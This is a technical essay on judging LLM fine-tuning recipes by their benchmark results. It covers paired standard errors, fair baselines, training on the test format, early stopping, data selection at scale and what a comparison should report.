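An experiment by Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, illustrates the difference between a recipe and a dataset. They fine-tuned Granite 7B, an IBM base model that scored 48% on MMLU, on a public instruction dataset called Tülu. With batches of 128 examples the model still scored 48%, and with batches of 3,840 it scored 50%. Someone who tried only the smaller batch would have concluded that the dataset did nothing for MMLU. (The larger batch may have had another advantage. In similar comparisons the researchers gave each run about the same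 number of updates, which would mean about 30 times as many examples for the larger batch.)

### Why stopping early is legitimate

Some of the models that O'Neill and colleagues trained became much worse at following instructions between two and eight epochs. This is a reason to stop at two epochs, but it doesn't count against the two-epoch model, because a developer who stops there won't use the eight-epoch one.

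A claim about a recipe can also be limited to short runs. Pareja and colleagues suggest smaller batches or higher learning rates for developers with little computing power, because models trained with those settings improved faster at first, though they ended with lower scores. The best recipe for 2 million examples may not be the best for 9 million, and a developer who can train on only 2 million needs the one that works best at that size.

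A developer can also do four two-epoch runs with the same amount of training as one eight-epoch run, and use them to try four learning rates or four random seeds.

The developer still needs to test more than the trained task. Thede and colleagues found large losses in conversation and other languages after one epoch, so a short run can do harm that the headline score doesn't reflect. A short run can also make a dataset look worse than it is, as the single-pass runs by Kopiczko and colleagues did.

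### Is the new checkpoint really different?

When two checkpoints answer the same questions, most of the answers don't change between right and wrong, and those questions contribute nothing to the difference in score. Only the changed answers do. If $w$ right answers turn wrong and $r$ wrong answers turn right on a test of $n$ questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{w + r - \frac{(w-r)^2}{n}}$$

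Suppose that fine-tuning changes 600 of the 14,042 MMLU answers from right to wrong and 500 from wrong to right. The net loss is 100 questions, or 0.71 percentage points. The paired standard error is 0.24 points, so the loss is about three standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 1.17 points.

If the developer treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.57 points at an accuracy of about 65%. The same loss is then only about 1.25 standard errors, with an interval from a loss of 1.83 points to a gain of 0.40. The developer might report that MMLU was unaffected, although the paired analysis gives fairly strong evidence of a small loss.

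Readers need both counts, or a list of the questions each checkpoint got right, to do this calculation, because the two overall scores are not enough. The list is a small file that developers could easily publish.

Even a paired difference of three standard errors applies only to these two checkpoints. Repeating the training with a different random seed could produce a larger drop in score, a smaller one or none. The standard error formula doesn't account for this variation because it treats both sets of weights as fixed.

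### Was the starting model tested fairly?

A gain is the difference between two scores, so a starting score that is too low produces a gain that isn't there. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found this problem in research on mathematical reasoning. They retested a group of models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model took the 30-problem AIME exams ten times. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between attempts:

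| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several mathematics tests, but Open-RS1 scored about the same as its starting model in the retest. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests.

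The weights were the same in all ten attempts, but the scores varied because the models sample each token partly at random. If each attempt has a standard deviation of about 5 points, the difference between two single attempts has a standard deviation of about 7. A model that hadn't improved would therefore appear to gain 7 points or more about one time in six. Averaging ten attempts per model cuts the standard error of the difference to a little over 2 points.

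Repeated attempts don't remove every kind of luck. STILL-3 leads the starting model by 6 points on the 2024 exam, which is more than two of these standard errors. But both models answered the same 30 problems each time, and some may happen to suit STILL-3. On the 2025 exam, its lead was 1.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that STILL-3 had not improved significantly.

Test conditions can also favour one model. Accuracy fell when the researchers limited the length of answers or left out the chat template used to train an instruction-tuned model. Changing only the hardware moved some AIME scores by 6 to 8 points. If a developer adjusts such conditions for the new model but tests the old one with default settings, the old model's score will probably be too low.

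Some gains remained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for several of the SFT runs, scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025. OpenThinker, which its developers made by fine-tuning that model on a larger model's written reasoning, scored 30.5% and 26.0%. Both gains exceed 18 points, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance in sampling.

Sampling luck matters less on MMLU. Log-likelihood scoring doesn't sample tokens, and when a model writes out its answers instead, the full test has enough questions to average out most of the luck. An unsuitable prompt can still make the starting score too low, as probably happened with Llama-3-8B in *Fragments to Facts*.

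### Knowledge or practice with the format?

A model can also gain on MMLU by getting better at multiple-choice tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much this matters. "Training on the test task" covers training on material that resembles a test's format or type of problem, but not training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating.

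They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report putting instruction data and question-and-answer text into pretraining. Newer models also tend to use more computation, so the researchers fitted a formula that separates the two effects:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

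$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above chance when $\log C$ passes $c_e$, and $\alpha$ is how fast it rises. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. $\varepsilon$ is noise.

The newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same set of questions like those in each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this fine-tuning, the newer models scored 0.5 points higher on both tests, a difference that is not statistically significant.

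Even this much fine-tuning did not erase the effect of pretraining. Models pretrained with more computation still scored higher, and the formula fitted the scores better than before. The researchers also reproduced the original gap using only older models. After one epoch of practice, the practised copies scored 8.6 points higher than the unpractised ones on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups practised further, each gap shrank to 0.6 points.

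Changing the format gave the same answer without any training. These are the newer models' advantages, in points, when the models chose among lettered options and when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts (the cloze format):

| Test | Lettered options | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 11.4 | 1.2 |

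The newer models were ahead only when the questions had lettered options, so most of their advantage was probably skill at that kind of question. If they had memorized the test questions or knew more, they should have been ahead in both formats.

Models can learn a format quickly. Before practice, the older models needed about as much pretraining computation as Pythia-6.9B to beat chance on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, models needed only about as much as Pythia-410M. A short fine-tuning run on an instruction dataset that contains exam-like questions could therefore raise an MMLU score a good deal without adding much knowledge. Some of the 4.8 points that LLaMA-13B gained from Flan V2 may have come this way.

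Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same task practice before comparing them. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, both the starting model and the fine-tuned one need that practice. Suppose the scores are 60% before fine-tuning and 64% after it. If practice brings both models to 65%, the four-point gain came from familiarity with the format. If practice brings the starting model to 65% and the fine-tuned model only to 63%, the model probably lost some knowledge during fine-tuning, and the original gain hid that loss.

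The practice questions used in this remedy may teach a few facts that the test needs, and the practised models are no longer the ones the developer means to use. The remedy helps explain where a gain came from, but a developer who only wants to know which checkpoint answers lettered questions better can compare the scores without it. Checking with the cloze format takes less compute, since it needs no training.

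### When the leader changes

The ranking of two recipes can depend on when the developer stops. Pareja and colleagues fine-tuned Granite 7B on about 825,000 examples of instruction following, textbook knowledge and skills such as coding. They compared three batch sizes and recorded the best MMLU score each one reached:

| Batch size | Best MMLU score (%) | Examples processed by then | Updates by then |
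|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51.6 | 2,099,328 | 16,401 |
| 3,840 | 52.6 | 3,694,080 | 962 |
| 7,680 | 52.9 | 8,885,760 | 1,157 |

Training with smaller batches raised scores faster per example, but the scores levelled off sooner. Runs with batches of 3,840 examples scored higher on MMLU than runs with batches of 7,680 until about 3.75 million examples, or four and a half epochs. On MT-Bench, the conversation test, they stayed ahead until about 8.5 million examples, or more than ten epochs. A developer who compared the two after three epochs would have chosen the smaller batch size, which was better for a three-epoch run but worse for a long one.

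The model with the smaller batch leads early partly because it has been updated twice as many times after the same number of examples. If the models had been compared after equal numbers of updates, a different one could have led from the start.

The evidence that the leading batch size changed is stronger than the evidence for the final ranking. Batches of 7,680 scored highest by 0.3 points, or about 42 questions, which is less than the standard error of one score. Some of the difference could be luck, because Pareja and colleagues used a single random seed and took each batch size's best score from many checkpoints tested on MMLU itself.

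Batches of 128, the smallest size, might also have done better if the researchers had adjusted the optimizer for batch size. Adam, the optimizer in these runs, scales each weight's update using a running average of its recent squared gradients. At the setting the researchers used throughout, a gradient's influence on that average halves after about 13.5 updates. That is about 52,000 examples with batches of 3,840, but only about 1,700 with batches of 128. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* notes that researchers often leave such settings alone when they change the batch size, and proposes keeping the half-life fixed in tokens instead.

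The best length for a training run also depends on the test. When Pareja and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, its GSM8K score was highest after 3.7 million examples, its MMLU score after 7.0 million and its MT-Bench score after 9.2 million.

Some drops in accuracy also grow late in training. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, training on partly known facts and training on a natural mixture of facts gave almost the same peak accuracy. After 50 epochs the mixture was 1.4 points behind, a gap that stopping at the peak would mostly avoid.

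### Can early signs predict the final result?

Pareja and colleagues argue that developers can often recognize a poor recipe early without relying on test scores. In their runs, the recipes that did best in the end had smaller gradients early in training and a higher training loss throughout. They suggest using these signs to end weak runs and save computation. If the signs are reliable, developers can learn something about a recipe from a short run.

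Both signs follow partly from the settings themselves. A lower learning rate keeps the training loss high for longer, and a larger batch makes the gradients smaller by averaging out noise. The researchers had already found that low learning rates and large batches did best, so they may have learned little from the early signs beyond which settings each run used. A model that is learning nothing also has a high training loss. The signs might help a developer choose among similar learning rates on one dataset, but the developer can't use them to compare datasets, because some texts are harder to predict than others.

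Early test scores can be misleading about which learning rate is best. Pareja and colleagues found that the model learned faster at first with higher rates, but the lowest of the four rates gave the best final MT-Bench score, 6.76 against 6.47 for the highest rate. This difference did not appear on MMLU, where the final score was 52% at all four rates.

### The middle of a long run is not a short run

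Researchers often study the effect of training length by testing checkpoints from one long run, which takes no extra training. But those checkpoints haven't gone through the low learning rates that end a completed run. In the eight-epoch comparison by O'Neill and colleagues described earlier, the model trained at a constant rate scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the model trained at a falling rate, and did worse on the customer's task.

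O'Neill and colleagues think the final low-rate updates recovered some of what the model had lost. But a cosine schedule that falls to zero averages about half its peak rate, so the constant-rate run had roughly twice as much learning rate in total. It may have lost more simply because it moved the model further from its starting weights. Training for four epochs at the constant rate would give about the same total as eight epochs on the cosine schedule. If that model also scored about 0.39, the low rates at the end would have no special benefit. The published comparison has only one run of each kind on one dataset, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

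In a comparison by Pareja and colleagues that used batches of 3,840, the learning rate schedule made little difference. Granite 7B scored 52.4% on MMLU with a constant rate and 52.5% with a cosine schedule, and its MT-Bench score was slightly higher with the constant rate. The schedule may have mattered little because large batches already average out much of the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise reduce. MMLU may also be less sensitive than IFEval to this kind of damage.

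The error can go in either direction. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may have lost more general ability than a completed run of the same length, but may also have learned more of the task. In the HotpotQA experiment described earlier, the third checkpoint of a seven-epoch run was two points more accurate than a completed three-epoch run. A developer who plans to release a three-epoch model should therefore train and test a three-epoch model.

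### Do small wins in data selection last?

Research on choosing training data relies heavily on small experiments. A typical study selects about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000 and shows that they train a better model than a random selection does. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such gains hold at the scale that developers of general assistants use. The researchers drew on a pool of 5.8 million examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two epochs in batches of 128, so a selection of 10,000 examples gives about 156 updates and one of 326,000 gives about 5,100.

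These are some of the average scores over seven tests, including MMLU:

| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Balanced random selection draws equally from each source in the pool. The researchers used NV-Embed and GTR, separate models that turn text into lists of numbers, to find training examples similar to sample test questions. RDS+ also finds similar examples, but uses the internal states of the model to be trained. IFD scores an example by how much its instruction helps a model predict the answer.

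NV-Embed beat random selection by half a point in both small experiments but lost to it by 2.2 points in the large one. GTR was no better than random selection with the small pool but beat it by 5.3 points with the large one. A researcher who tested only the small pool might have published NV-Embed and dropped GTR. RDS+ did best in every experiment, so a small experiment can also lead to the right choice.

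The table doesn't isolate the effect of training length, because the researchers selected separate data for each test in the first two columns but one dataset for all seven tests in the last. They also trained only one model per result for every method except random selection, so half-point differences are unreliable.

LESS, an older method that compares the weight changes different examples would cause, beat balanced random selection by two points with the small pool. The researchers lacked the resources to run it on the large pool, so the study doesn't show whether its advantage would have lasted.

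Small experiments can also leave out the computation a method requires. RDS+ has to process the whole pool before training starts. When Ivison and colleagues counted that computation, RDS+ became worthwhile only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more. For smaller selections, a developer could do better by choosing examples at random and using the saved computation for more training.

In the 326,000-example comparison, the model trained on the RDS+ selection had the higher average score but did worse on MMLU, scoring 50.2% against 51.5% for the model trained on a balanced random selection. This happened even though the researchers had used sample MMLU questions to help choose the RDS+ data. The higher average came largely from GSM8K, where the RDS+ model scored 35.2% against 21.8%. With a newer model and a different data pool, RDS+ was ahead on MMLU by 0.4 points, so the loss may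 be specific to the first set of experiments.

### What to report

Showing that dataset A is better than dataset B takes more than one short run on each. The table gives a fairly complete design and the training it requires, in epochs, for two datasets of similar size.

| Part of the design | What it rules out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, each with a completed schedule | A ranking that holds at only one length, and effects of an unfinished schedule | 15 epochs per dataset, against 8 for one long run with saved checkpoints |
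| Four learning rates tried on each dataset, in two-epoch runs | A win that comes from settings that suit one dataset | 8 epochs per dataset |
| Three random seeds for every final run | A win by one lucky run | 30 more epochs per dataset |
| MMLU and a test of written answers at every length | A gain on the task that hides a loss elsewhere | Testing 12 models per dataset, plus the starting model |
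| A stopping rule written down before training | Choosing the length that makes one dataset look best | No computation, but perhaps a slightly worse final model |

The total is 53 epochs per dataset, compared with one for the simplest run. A smaller version could train for one and four epochs, with two seeds at each length, and try three learning rates for one epoch each. That takes 13 epochs per dataset and would still detect a large change in ranking between one and four epochs.

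The training lengths tested should cover the range the claim is about. If the developer claims only that A is better for two-epoch runs, only two-epoch runs are needed. If the datasets differ in size, the same number of epochs gives different numbers of updates, so the report should list both epochs and updates.

Tuning the learning rate matters most when comparing training methods. O'Neill and colleagues compared AdamW, the usual optimizer, with the newer Muon, and found that Muon worked best at about a third of AdamW's best rate. At AdamW's best rate, Muon would have looked worse than it is. They also compared constant and cosine schedules for LoRA in six pairs of runs at each of several rates. The constant schedule gave a lower validation loss in all six pairs at $10^{-4}$, but the cosine schedule did so in all six at $10^{-3}$, which was the better rate for LoRA. Trying several rates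 for each method takes more compute, and the best rate may still change with the length of the run. Tuning at all four lengths would take 60 epochs per dataset instead of 8.

Repeating a run with different seeds shows whether a difference is larger than the usual variation between runs. Suppose runs of the same recipe give MMLU scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 0.71 points, as large as the loss in the paired example above. With three runs per dataset, the standard error falls to 0.41 points, and with ten to 0.22. Three seeds are therefore enough to confirm a two-point gain but not a half-point gain.

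These training seeds are different from repeated tests of the same model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend testing a model at least ten times on benchmarks as small as AIME. Repeated tests take little compute because they need no training, but they don't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good model.

General tests can change how we judge a method. In the optimizer comparison, the models trained with Muon and AdamW did about equally well on the customers' tasks, but the Muon models scored 0.09 higher on IFEval on average. The tests should also include some that the developer didn't use when choosing the data. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, OpenThinker2 scored higher than its predecessor, OpenThinker, on AIME 2024 (53.0% against 30.5%), but lower on MATH500, another set of competition problems (81.6% against 88.3%). The researchers found such declines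 on tests that OpenThinker2's developers hadn't reported, and suspect that the developers had fitted the training data too closely to the tests they did report.

As a stopping rule, a developer could consider only the training lengths that lower MMLU by no more than one point, and choose the one that gives the most accurate written answers on 1,000 held-out prompts. The developer would apply this rule to both datasets, even if that means training for different lengths, and report final scores on questions not used to make the choice. Publishing the scores at every length lets readers with a different training budget make their own choice.

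A developer who can do only one short run on each dataset can still publish a useful comparison of two checkpoints. The report should give the length of the runs, the settings, and how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
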